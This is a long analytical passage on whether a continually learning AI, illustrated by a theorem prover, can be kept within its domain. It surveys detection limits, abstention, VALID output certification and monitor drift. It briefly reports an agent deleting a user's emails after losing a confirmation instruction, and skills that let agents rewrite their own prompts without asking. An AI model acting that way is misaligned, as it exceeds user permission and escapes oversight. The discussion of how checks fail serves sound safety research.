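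Part of the difficulty is that open-ended search is usually indirect. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designers want, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Their example is evolution, imagined as a search for beneficial intelligence. It rewarded survival and reproduction, but it produced people who enjoy rich food enough to make themselves ill and who use birth control. The prover's builders might likewise want important theorems but reward surprising ones. The prover could then come to favour whatever tends to produce surprises, perhaps a particular group of unusual users.

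Ecoffet and colleagues were undecided about whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search. Prediction looks hopeless because small changes at the start can have large effects much later, but the process as a whole may still have regularities that designers could use. They also thought it might be good for agents to outgrow what the search rewarded, as people did when they began to pursue justice or art for its own sake, but the designers of a restricted prover want to prevent this.

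Sheth and colleagues add that guidance can go out of date as the system and its surroundings change. In one of their examples, which involved no open-ended discovery, a user of the agent OpenClaw had told it to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, a step that condensed the earlier text dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. If builders rely on instructions to keep a system in its domain, the restriction can fail before the system does anything novel.

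### Learning when nothing new comes in

Some systems keep improving without new data from outside. AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules, and became an expert by playing against itself. Steven Byrnes treats this as a central example of real continual learning. He means learning in which a system forms new concepts, builds on them, and discovers things that nobody has shown it. By contrast, a longer context window or a better filing system only helps a system keep track of information.

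Byrnes makes the same point about people by imagining a country of geniuses sealed off from the world for a hundred years with only a virtual reality to live in. By the end, they would have developed entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. Mathematicians locked in a building could likewise develop new mathematics, since they need little more than paper and one another. A critic replied that babies locked in the same building would not even learn to speak, because people need a great deal of data before they can work alone. The mathematicians would already have years of schooling. AlphaZero needed no such preparation, but it had exact rules and every game was scored automatically.

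This kind of learning does not by itself teach a system about the outside world, because computation adds no information to its inputs. After millions of games, AlphaZero still has no information about which country its programmers live in. A prover that worked only on theorems it had generated itself could become far better at mathematics without learning anything more about shipping firms. Its knowledge would stay within the domain, though its methods could become useful elsewhere. New facts about the world come from the prover's users.

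In 2026 Byrnes argued that a system cannot acquire this ability to learn by imitating a system that has it. Suppose a program learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps by repeatedly changing its own weights. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learns to predict each of the program's moves, and its builders then freeze its weights and let it play. Byrnes expects the transformer to reproduce the kind of play it was trained on, but not to keep improving for another ten million steps as the original program would. To do that, it would have to reproduce millions of weight changes using only its temporary internal activity. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by considering every possible program, but a real network can't. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where a learning process leads is to run it.

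In another thought experiment, which nobody had carried out, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting several textbooks on the subject in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not develop the subject further. The idea of an eigenvector depends on matrix multiplication, which depends on the idea of a matrix, and a network with a fixed number of layers can build only so many new ideas on top of one another each time it reads the text.

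Several people disagreed. One argued that a model can write out what it has understood so far and then start from that explanation, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations suited to itself. Byrnes replied that the same unchanged weights would have to understand these notes from scratch each time, just as they would a textbook. Others thought the limit came from the transformer's design, and that a network with a large lasting internal state might avoid it. Byrnes accepted that such a network could exist but not that anyone could train it in practice. One reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate a simple rule for choosing among slot machines. The network saw only 50 steps at a time in training but kept learning up to step 100. This result counts against the strongest version of the claim, although the rule is far simpler than how a person masters a new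 science.

Byrnes also doubted that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. When someone pointed to a recent success in mathematics, Byrnes objected that the system had relied on the proof checker Lean, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. Much of the mathematics that general models have since produced, including the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, makes it harder to argue that they do badly whenever a problem is new. These results do not settle whether a frozen model can build up a new field over many years.

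If Byrnes is right, a prover that only kept notes in a file would stay fairly close to the concepts in its original training, which would limit both its discoveries and how far it could stray. A prover that updated its weights on proofs checked by Lean would be a real continual learner in Byrnes's sense, and it would have a reliable checker. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that weight-based learning may be closer than people assume, which would be a problem for alignment research that assumes frozen weights.

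### What pushes a learner outward

A system can keep learning inside its domain, but it may gain more by going outside, partly because the useful problems inside run out. AdA, a DeepMind agent, trained on a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, but Hughes and colleagues report that its abilities began to level off after about a month. They attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the network. They expect POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, to level off too once the agents can handle every terrain the program can generate.

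Neither system attempted to leave its domain, but developers are tempted to widen the domain when progress slows. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes the stagnation of self-improving systems to a shortage of new, learnable information. Its proposed remedies include expanding the system's capacity and having it actively seek information. For the prover, that might mean a larger network and access to outside sources.

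Mathematics can't run out in this way, but Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system exploring all of it could get lost in obscure results. They propose to steer such systems with models trained on large amounts of human text, which have absorbed what people find interesting. This would make a theorem prover more useful by giving it knowledge about people, which its builders had tried to keep out.

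A learner can also make its own problems without leaving its domain. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, points out that most systems that do this still depend on something fixed, such as a code interpreter or a mathematical checker. The mix of tasks changes while the environment stays the same. If the prover invented its own theorems in Lean, its training distribution would shift, perhaps a long way, but Lean could still check every problem.

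A system may also learn about the outside world because doing so helps it work within its domain. Suppose one proof technique solves 90% of the problems from shipping firms and 30% of those from universities, and a second technique does the reverse. If half of the problems come from each group and the prover has time to try only one technique per problem, it will solve 60% of them without knowing who sent each one, and 90% if it knows. Training that rewards solved problems would therefore favour a prover that learned to tell its users apart, even if it had no wish to leave mathematics.

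### How far the abilities have spread in experiments

DeepMind tried to build an open-ended learner. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with ramps, movable objects and up to three players. A program generates the landscape and the game. Each player's goal is a combination of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow one. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's is not to be seen. Players earn a reward for every moment their goal is met.

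Training on a fixed mix of these games did not work well enough. Instead, a program kept adjusting the mix to suit the agents' current performance, and each generation of agents learned partly from the one before. After 700,000 different games, the final agent earned at least some reward in every test level that people could solve. It could play capture the flag, which it had not trained on. In unfamiliar situations, it often experimented until it reached a rewarding state. About 30 minutes of further training on a new game could greatly improve its performance, while an agent trained from scratch often failed completely.

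These abilities generalized widely within XLand, but every game had the same physics, controls and basic objects. Earning some reward is also a much lower standard than playing well. The agent could not be tested on mathematics or conversation because it had no means of attempting either.

SIMA 2, DeepMind's successor from 2025, starts with much broader knowledge. In *SIMA 2*, SIMA Team (2025) trained a small version of Gemini to play video games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. Without this training, the small model succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks in the games they tested, and a larger Gemini at 7.0%. Evidently, a model can know a lot about the world and still be bad at acting in it.

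The researchers then tested SIMA 2 on games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks of 26 out of 50 types, while its predecessor had managed 2. Gemini's training data presumably included a lot about Minecraft, one of the most written-about games in the world. The researchers also used ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, to test whether SIMA 2 could teach itself. One copy of Gemini set tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another copy of Gemini scored a video of each attempt out of 100. SIMA 2 then trained on its scored attempts.

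The agent at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks, where the pass mark was 50, but it eventually passed them all. Its average score rose above that of people with several hours' experience of the game. Gemini provided both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the improvement may have been in getting high scores from Gemini rather than in playing the game. But when people guided the agent through the game, it got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

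SIMA 2 also practised in realistic city scenes made by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The tasks were mainly about finding the way to something, so the transfer was between fairly similar skills.

Open-ended training made SIMA 2 more general across games but somewhat less capable outside virtual worlds. It scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. SIMA Team consider these losses modest. SIMA 2 also had trouble with combat and long tasks, and it could remember only a short stretch of what it had done.

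Text-based games have had the opposite effect on mathematics. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the self-play experiments of Liu and colleagues, who had used only three games. A language model wrote 26 new games within fixed templates that controlled the rewards and hidden information. A second model programmed each game separately from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions did not match. They made 336 variants by changing the rules, size or notation.

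A model with 4 billion weights was first trained on games that a larger model had played against itself, and then the smaller model played against itself. The table shows its average score on 13 tests of mathematics, general knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---:|
| None beyond the base model | 45.5 |
| Larger model's play in the original three games | 60.6 |
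| Larger model's answers to reasoning problems, no games | 60.8 |
| Larger model's play in the expanded set of games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by the model's own self-play | 64.9 |

Scores rose more with more game families, but most of the gain came simply from learning from a larger model. Expanding the set of games added 1.9 points, and self-play added another 2.4. The templates, which the system could not change, also limited the supply of games.

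Transfer from games is not automatic either. *Stratagem* (2026) observes that what a model learns in self-play can stay tied to the game, because the reward for winning is the same whether the model uses a narrow trick or a general method. The paper adds a reward for reasoning that looks abstract enough to use elsewhere, which improved results in mathematics and programming. The prover's builders could in principle do the reverse and penalise methods that seem too general, but this would discourage the kind of reasoning that lets the prover use a result in number theory to solve a problem in geometry.

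## Can a system tell when it has left its domain?

If builders can't keep a learning system within its domain, they will want a check that detects when it leaves. The check could look for inputs outside the domain the builders named or for inputs unlike those the system learned from, and an input can easily meet one of these criteria without meeting the other.

Suppose the domain of a company's driverless cars includes carrying passengers on freeways. One of the cars reaches a construction closure where police cars are holding back traffic, and nothing in its training data resembles this. A check that the car is on a permitted type of road would not catch the problem. A good safety record over many miles would not rule out such problems either, because it mostly reflects common situations.

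The shipping firm's route problems are the opposite case. They fall outside the mathematics that the prover's builders had in mind, but they closely resemble the graph theory in its training data, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would not flag them.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Learning theory can limit how badly a rule will do on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the prover has a fast component that guesses whether a statement is true, so that it can decide whether to look for a proof or a disproof. The component learned from textbook theorems, and now a shipping firm sends it statements about routes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for yes-or-no rules of this kind. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it is

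error on new inputs ≤ error in the training domain + ½d + λ

where d is a distance between the two domains and λ is the error of the best single rule for both, with its error rates in the two domains added together.

Two rules that the component could have learned may disagree more often on textbook theorems than on the firm's statements, or less often. The quantity ½d is the largest gap between these two rates of disagreement, over all pairs of such rules. It doesn't count differences between the domains that no such rule could pick up.

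Suppose the component is wrong about 2% of textbook theorems. The pair of rules with the largest gap disagree on 10% of the theorems and 40% of the firm's statements, so ½d is 0.30. The best joint rule is wrong 2% of the time on the theorems and 3% on the firm's statements, so λ is 0.05. The bound is then

0.02 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.37

The proof compares the component with the joint rule. On the firm's statements, the component's error is at most the joint rule's error (0.03) plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most 0.02 + 0.02 on textbook theorems, and at most 0.30 higher on the firm's statements.

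The component's error rate may be much lower than 37%, but the bound doesn't guarantee that. If ½d rises to 0.43, the bound reaches 0.50, which is no better than tossing a coin. If ½d reaches its maximum of 1, the bound is 1.07, and no error rate can exceed 1.

Builders can estimate the distance without knowing which of the firm's statements are true. They train a second program to tell the firm's statements from textbook theorems, and the better it does, the further apart the domains are. Ben-David and colleagues tried this with Amazon reviews, training classifiers to recognise favourable reviews of one type of product and testing them on reviews of clothing. The classifiers made more errors when the original product was further from clothing by this measure, so it was useful for ranking the domains. But for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half, so the bound guaranteed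 almost nothing.

The last term, λ, is harder to estimate. Suppose each of the firm's statements is that no route is shorter than the one the firm already uses. Nearly all of these statements are true if the firm plans well and false if it plans badly, but a component that processes only their surface features might not be able to distinguish the two cases. An available rule might work for both the textbooks and a firm that plans well, even though none works for both the textbooks and a firm that plans badly. To find out which case they are in, the builders need labels from the new domain that correctly mark some of the firm's statements as true or false.

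Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled examples from the new domain would not need to adapt the old rule. In one illustration of their theory, once there are about 3,130 such examples, no amount of old data helps. They ignored λ in their experiments on product reviews because words of praise mean much the same thing for any product.

The prover can get some labels itself by searching for proofs, which the kernel then checks. But the kernel can't determine whether a statement is the kind of mathematics the builders meant.

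### What no detector can guarantee

Domain adaptation means adjusting a rule for a new domain, usually with labelled examples from the old domain and unlabelled ones from the new. A natural method is to give more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes tasks that look identical in the available data, although this reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in another. Builders who have only that data can't know whether reweighting will help or hurt.

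More data helps only to a limited extent. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner assumed that the two domains were closely related and that a rule from a small family fitted the new task perfectly. Even under these assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of these examples can be unlabelled, which makes them easier to collect, but the set of possible Lean statements is infinite.

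The prover would not have to do well on unfamiliar inputs if it could reliably detect them. Fang, Li and colleagues studied when this is possible for a learner that has seen only examples from inside its domain, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection learnable if some method, given enough of those examples, gets as close as you like to the best available detector for every kind of outside input under consideration. They prove that detection is not learnable for any useful family of rules if the outside inputs can be anything.

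One obstacle is that the same input can come from inside or outside the domain. Suppose one type of network problem makes up 1% of what mathematicians send and 20% of what shipping firms send. If firms send 1% of all problems, about five in six problems of this type come from mathematicians, and the prover should accept them. If firms send half of all problems, 20 in 21 come from firms, and the prover should reject them. A prover trained only on mathematicians' problems has no data on how many problems firms send or of what types, so it could not learn which case applies from more of the same data.

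Detection can fail even without overlap. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of inputs that the family can sort into two groups in every possible way. A finite VC dimension, which neural networks of a fixed size generally have, normally guarantees that a rule can be learned from enough examples. But Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable with such a family if some rule in it accepts infinitely many inputs and every input is rejected by at least one rule. Roughly speaking, outside inputs can fall in any of the gaps between training examples, and a limited family of rules can't exclude every gap.

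Detection is possible under narrower conditions. A large enough network can learn it if there are finitely many possible inputs and those inside the domain don't overlap with those outside. A chess program would meet the first condition because the number of chess positions is finite. Comparing each new input with its nearest training examples is also enough if the space of inputs is bounded and every outside input is at least some minimum distance from the domain. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of in-domain inputs, detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single rule can be nearly the best at both accepting those inputs and rejecting whatever comes from outside.

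A recipe is probably different enough from a Lean theorem for the prover to detect it, but a shipping firm's theorem is not. Fang and colleagues consider it an open question when such near cases can be solved. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the theory to the measures practitioners commonly use and again found that detection can be learned in some cases but not in others.

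*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) considers the existing theory too pessimistic, because detectors often work reasonably well in practice. It distinguishes uniform learnability, where one number of examples is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number can depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform standard. This only partly reassures the prover's builders, who could know that a detector will work with enough data but not how much is enough.

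### Declining to answer

A system can also reduce its errors by abstaining on some inputs. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved that this can work for any training distribution and any new inputs, even if an adversary chooses the inputs after studying the trained rule. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits them with the first abstention guarantee covering every family of rules with a finite VC dimension.

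The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary rule on labelled examples. It then looks for a rival rule that gives the same answers on all the training examples but different answers on many of the new inputs. It rejects every input on which the two rules disagree, then looks for another rival. It stops when no rival disagrees with the trained rule on more than a small fraction ε of the new inputs, not counting those already rejected. The correct rule is a possible rival, because it fits the training examples. So when Rejectron stops, at most a fraction ε of the new inputs are both accepted and answered wrongly.

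Suppose there are n labelled examples and n new inputs, and the family of rules has VC dimension d (here a measure of complexity, not distance). With probability at least 1 − δ, the system gives wrong answers to at most 2ε of future new inputs and rejects at most ε of inputs like those in training, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

For d = 10, n = 10 million examples and δ = 0.01, this allows wrong answers on up to about 2.3% of new inputs and rejection of up to about 1.2% of familiar ones. With 100,000 examples, the limits rise to about 20% and 10%.

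The share of new inputs that the system may reject is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. If it is 0.30, the system in the first example rejects at most about 31% of new inputs. If the distributions have nothing in common, the system may reject every new input.

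Rejectron also needs a large batch of new inputs before it can select which to reject. Otherwise an adversary could find one mistake and repeat it thousands of times, because the copies look suspicious only as a group. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwriting classifiers trained on eight lower-case letters. For each letter, their adversary took one misclassified image and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, an existing method that doesn't use the new inputs as a group, failed on these copies, although its error rate was only 0.81% on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A simple version of their approach made few errors in both tests, and most of what it rejected was adversarial copies or capitals.

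The prover answers people one at a time, so it couldn't run such a check before every reply. But its builders could run the check on each day's problems before the prover learns from them, and send any suspicious cluster to a human supervisor.

The guarantee also assumes that the right answer to an input does not change. A theorem stays true, but a proof that used to pass can fail after a new release of Lean. Another assumption is that some rule in the family is always right. If the best rule is wrong 2% of the time, no method can guarantee that wrong answers on new inputs and rejections of familiar ones will both stay below 5%.

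Rejectron rejects inputs that the system might get wrong. If the prover can reliably solve the shipping firm's problems, this kind of abstention gives it no reason to refuse them.

### Halting on unfamiliar states

In another of the eleven proposals, narrow reward modelling, Hubinger discusses a system that halts when it reaches an unfamiliar state. People judge behaviour on one narrow task, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. A second system learns to do what the reward model scores highly. Those scores are reliable only in situations similar to the ones people judged, so the system should halt in unfamiliar ones.

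This boundary check is only as reliable as its detector, and stopping can cause problems of its own. If the prover halts, a user loses some time, but a car that halts in a freeway lane can cause a crash. Halting on anything unfamiliar would also hinder research, since a theorem about a newly defined kind of object is unfamiliar but still mathematics.

### Certifying the output

The checks so far decide whether to trust an input or state. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, check the output instead. Their system combines a capable language model L, which knows about many subjects, with a much smaller guide model G, trained on text from the domain. Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

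1. L proposes a reply y to the user's input x.
2. VALID computes L(y | x), the probability that L gives this reply to x, and G(y), the probability that G produces the same text without seeing x.
3. If log₂[L(y | x) / G(y)] is no more than kN, the system returns the reply. Here N is the length of the reply in tokens, and k is a limit that the builders choose.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T attempts in total. If every attempt fails, the system abstains.

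For the combined system M, Emde and colleagues prove that every reply y and every possible input x satisfy

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

VALID accepts a reply y only if L(y | x), the probability that L proposes it on any one attempt, is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). The probability that L proposes an accepted reply within T attempts is therefore at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

Suppose a reply has 10 tokens, k is 4 and T is 1. If the reply is about tax fraud and G gives each token an average probability of 1/256, then G(y) is 2⁻⁸⁰. The bound is 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion. If the reply is in the domain and G gives each token a probability of 1/8, the bound is 2¹⁰. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't restrict this reply.

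The bound holds even if a user finds a prompt that jailbreaks L. A prompt that makes L very likely to write about tax fraud raises L(y | x), so VALID rejects the reply. An attacker would need a prompt that makes the forbidden reply unlikely enough to pass, and L would still have to generate it by chance.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. For medicine, they used an L with 8 billion weights and a G with 184 million. They set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of the text from inside each domain. In all three tests, the certified probability that the system would output a given outside sample was then below one in 10 billion for 95% of those samples, whatever the prompt.

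Tighter certificates made the medical system less useful. Without any restriction, L scored 73.4% on a set of medical research questions. With VALID, an answer counted only if it was correct and VALID accepted it. The score was then 66.7% when the certificates limited the probability of every out-of-domain reply in the test set to at most one in 100,000, and 47.7% when the limit was one in 10 billion.

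Each certificate covers one exact reply, and there may be many ways to say the same forbidden thing. If there were a billion ways to word a piece of tax-fraud advice, and each had at most a one in 10 billion chance of appearing, the chance of the system giving that advice in some form would be at most 10%. The researchers also estimated the worst case from a sample of outside text, because nobody can list every forbidden reply.

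G also evaluates the reply without the question. In one of the paper's examples, a tax chatbot could correctly reply "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, but VALID might accept the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower. G may also fail to distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so VALID can keep a system on its subject without improving its advice.

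### When the large model keeps learning

The bound contains k, N, T and G, but not L. The acceptance test uses L, but the proof works for any probabilities L might assign. The certificate therefore still holds after every update to L, as long as the builders don't change G, k or T and VALID uses the updated model's probabilities. It also covers learning through context and stored memory, since those only change the input x and the bound holds for every x.

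According to the argument from a fixed observer, a check that stops learning might eventually fail as the system's results become stranger. VALID fails safely because it rejects any output to which the guide assigns too low a probability, but this means it also rejects new work inside the domain.

Suppose the prover uses VALID with k = 4 and T = 1, and there is a valid 50-token proof that relies on an unfamiliar technique. G gives each token an average probability of 1/256. Before L learns the technique, it gives each token a probability of 1/32. The ratio per token is 2³, which is within the limit of 2⁴, so VALID would accept the proof, but the chance that L would write it is 2⁻²⁵⁰, which is practically zero. Once L has learned the technique and gives each token a probability of 1/2, the ratio per token is 2⁷, and VALID rejects the proof even though the kernel would have accepted it. However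 L changes, the probability that the system returns this proof is at most 2²⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁰⁰.

Raising k to 7 would let the proof through but weaken the protection elsewhere. The bound for the 10-token reply about tax fraud would rise from less than one in a trillion to about one in a thousand.

The builders could instead retrain G on the new technique and calculate new certificates. They would then have to decide which of L's results belong in G's training data, which is the original boundary problem again. If they added every proof the system returned, G could gradually move out of the domain along with L.

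VALID would not stop the shipping firm either. A guide model trained on graph theory would probably assign a fairly high likelihood to proofs about the firm's routes, so the certificate would barely restrict such proofs.

### Detection from internal features

A boundary check can also look at how the network processes an input. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested this with two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activity in each layer into simpler features. After discarding features common in all kinds of text, they kept the ten strongest in each layer. They recorded which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next when the model reads text from inside the domain. A new text gets a high anomaly score if its features follow one another in unusual ways. The method needs no examples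 from outside the domain and no change to the model's weights.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared it with a strong existing method, which uses the ratio between the probabilities that the original model and a copy fine-tuned on the domain assign to a text. The table shows how often each method wrongly flags text from inside the domain when set to catch 95% of text from outside. These results are for the smaller model, with 2 billion weights.

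| Inside the domain | Outside the domain | False alarms, internal features (%) | False alarms, probability ratio (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One section of a news collection (average of four) | The other sections | 36 | 73 |
| Some types of voice command | Other types | 15 | 15 |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 62 | 0.7 |
| 150 specific types of request | Other requests | 83 | 56 |

The new method was better at telling the news sections apart, but much worse at a task that looks easier, telling newsgroup posts from film reviews. It did worst when the domain consisted of 150 specific types of request. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features were too coarse, so that many different requests activated the same ones. A model with 9 billion weights gave fewer false alarms on the film reviews and the 150 types of request, but more on the news sections and voice commands. Even the better results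 would be a burden for the prover, because if its check flagged 15% of genuine mathematics, someone would have to review about one problem in seven or let the prover refuse it.

Unlike VALID's bound, this check depends on the weights of the model it inspects. If an update changes which features the prover uses for number theory, the recorded patterns may no longer describe ordinary mathematics, and the builders would have to collect them again, using problems they already knew to be inside the domain.

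Shaheen and Mendelson also looked at the articles from outside the domain that their method most confidently placed inside it. When the domain was business news, these were mostly science and technology articles about company finances, such as a report on Intel's profits. When the domain was science and technology, they were often business articles about software releases or telephone networks. Each article had only one section label, but its content belonged to both sections. A theorem about shipping routes is ambiguous in the same way, and the prover may well use the same features for it as for other network problems.

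## What happens to the boundary when a deployed system keeps learning?

If the prover's weights change, checks that rely on its internal features can go out of date, as can tests its builders ran before release. How soon this happens depends on what the system can change about itself. Most AI products in 2026 can add to their memory, but their weights stay the same.

### What deployed systems already learn

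ChatGPT began saving notes about its users in April 2024, mostly when they told it to. A year later OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that picks out things to remember from past conversations without being told to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announces a more capable version, which the company began releasing in June 2026. It revises the notes as time passes, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. Users can read a summary of the notes and correct it.

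In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature with the same name for agents that companies run on its platform. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a scheduled process searches past sessions for recurring mistakes, methods that several agents have settled on and a team's shared preferences. It then reorganises the agents' memory, either automatically or after a person reviews the changes. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that the process can read up to 100 sessions and leaves the original memory intact. Harvey, which uses these agents for legal drafting, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests, so companies have a strong reason to turn the feature on.

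OpenAI followed in September with Dots, personal agents that run all the time. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that they learn from users' feedback and can carry a project from one app to another. Agents can also store skills, which are instructions or small programs for later use. Sheth and colleagues report that a public registry for the agent OpenClaw grew to more than 5,400 skills within 60 days of its launch. Some OpenClaw skills let an agent rewrite its own configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user.

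All of this changes the text a model reads. In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that the weights of frontier models were frozen once companies released them, so praising a chatbot did not change them. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted that researchers would find a satisfying solution to continual learning during the year. The memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced still work through stored text. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes current continual learning as large collections of text files that software inserts into the context window when they seem relevant.

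Cursor's Composer, which retrains on users' reactions, is the main exception. In a comparison with real users, Jackson and colleagues found that the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Tab, Cursor's model for suggesting code, had an even shorter cycle, in which the company took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

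A system may be able to learn a job without weight updates. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies discard their most valuable data by not learning from use. But it also presents the opposing view, that a large enough context window could hold the six months of experience an employee needs to become productive. A prover that learned through its context window could still drift out of mathematics, because memory alone can change an agent's behaviour a great deal.

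### How a system changes what people send it

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe learning after release as a rule that updates a system's internal state. In symbols,

z′ = U(z, x, y, r)

where z is the current state, x the input, y the reply, r the feedback and z′ the state in which the system handles its next input. The next input usually depends on y as well. People read a reply before they decide what to ask next, and an agent may choose its own next input, for example by opening a file. A learning system therefore helps to create its own distribution shift.

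Suppose that businesses send 1% of the prover's problems at release and mathematicians send the rest. Each update makes the prover slightly better at business problems, which attracts more of them, and the ratio of business problems to other problems grows by a fifth. After n updates the ratio is

1.2ⁿ × 1/99

so businesses send 6% of the problems after 10 updates, 49% after 25 and 99% after 50. The share never rises by more than 5 percentage points in one update. If the builders set an alarm to go off when the share jumps by 10 points from one update to the next, it will never go off. An alarm that compares each update with release day would go off at the 14th, but only if it could recognise a business problem.

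The growth rate is invented, and real growth would slow as firms ran out of problems. A frozen prover would also attract more business problems as firms discovered what it could do, but it would not get better at them, so the shift toward business problems would probably level off sooner.

The problems themselves can change just as gradually. Imagine the shipping firm's requests over a year:

1. The firm asks for a proof of a general theorem about shortest paths, which could come from a textbook.
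2. It asks for the same result for a network of 40 points, with its own distances as the numbers.
3. It asks the prover to show that some route through all 40 points costs less than a given amount. The obvious proof is to give such a route, so the proof is now a sailing plan.
4. It adds the probability that each port will be closed.
5. It asks which price brings in the most money, given a formula for how demand falls as the price rises.
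6. It leaves out the formula and supplies a table of past sales. The prover has to show that some short formula fits the table to within 2%.

To prove the last statement, the prover will probably look for such a formula, a simple model of the firm's customers. Every request is a valid Lean statement, the kernel accepts every proof, and each request differs only slightly from the one before. By the end of the year, the prover is planning voyages and predicting how people respond to prices, but no single request clearly took it outside mathematics. If it trains on its successful proofs, it will also get better at this work, and other firms will have a reason to send similar requests.

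### Why a test at release says little

Machine learning students are taught to keep training and testing separate. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that letting models keep learning after release breaks this rule, so their earlier safety tests may no longer be valid.

Pacchiardi and colleagues make a fuller version of this argument. A benchmark measures how a system behaves at release, but a learning system starts to change with its first user. Monitoring after release only partly solves the problem, because developers calibrate their monitors on the released version. These monitors may flag things the system has since learned to do properly and miss faults that come from new ways of reasoning.

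Ideally, developers would repeat every test after every change, but a general-purpose system that adapts to each user changes too often for that. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose running many copies of a system through long simulated histories of use, with scripted inputs, simulated users who react to its replies, or tasks that the system chooses itself. At intervals, testers would switch off learning and measure what each copy can do and what it tends to do. The results would show what kinds of behaviour the system can develop, and testers could use them to train a monitor that predicts how a copy in real use will change.

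For the prover, one simulated history could be a year of requests from the shipping firm, but the testers would have to think of including such a firm. Rare problems would be hard to find even with realistic simulations. If 1% of real histories ended badly, testers who ran 300 simulated histories would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing no bad result. Among a million users who each had their own copy, 1% would be 10,000 people.

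### Small differences and separate end states

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles to their own proposal. The first is that a system may be so sensitive to small differences that nobody can predict how it will change. In a chaotic system, a small difference d₀ between two copies grows roughly as

d(t) = d₀ e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is above zero. Suppose the difference doubles with every session. A difference of one part in a million would then reach full size after about 20 sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 10 sessions. Weather forecasters have this problem, although they understand the equations of the atmosphere well.

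The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, known as attractors, and its history determines which one it reaches. Suppose the prover picks three of its earlier proofs at random before writing a new one, and copies whichever style most of them use. If a share p of its proofs are by contradiction, the share after the next update is on average

p′ = 3p² − 2p³

which is the probability that at least two of the three are by contradiction. A copy that starts at 49% falls to about 8% after ten updates, while a copy that starts at 51% rises to about 92%. If the testers started every copy below 50%, they would see the habit die out each time and might conclude that it always does.

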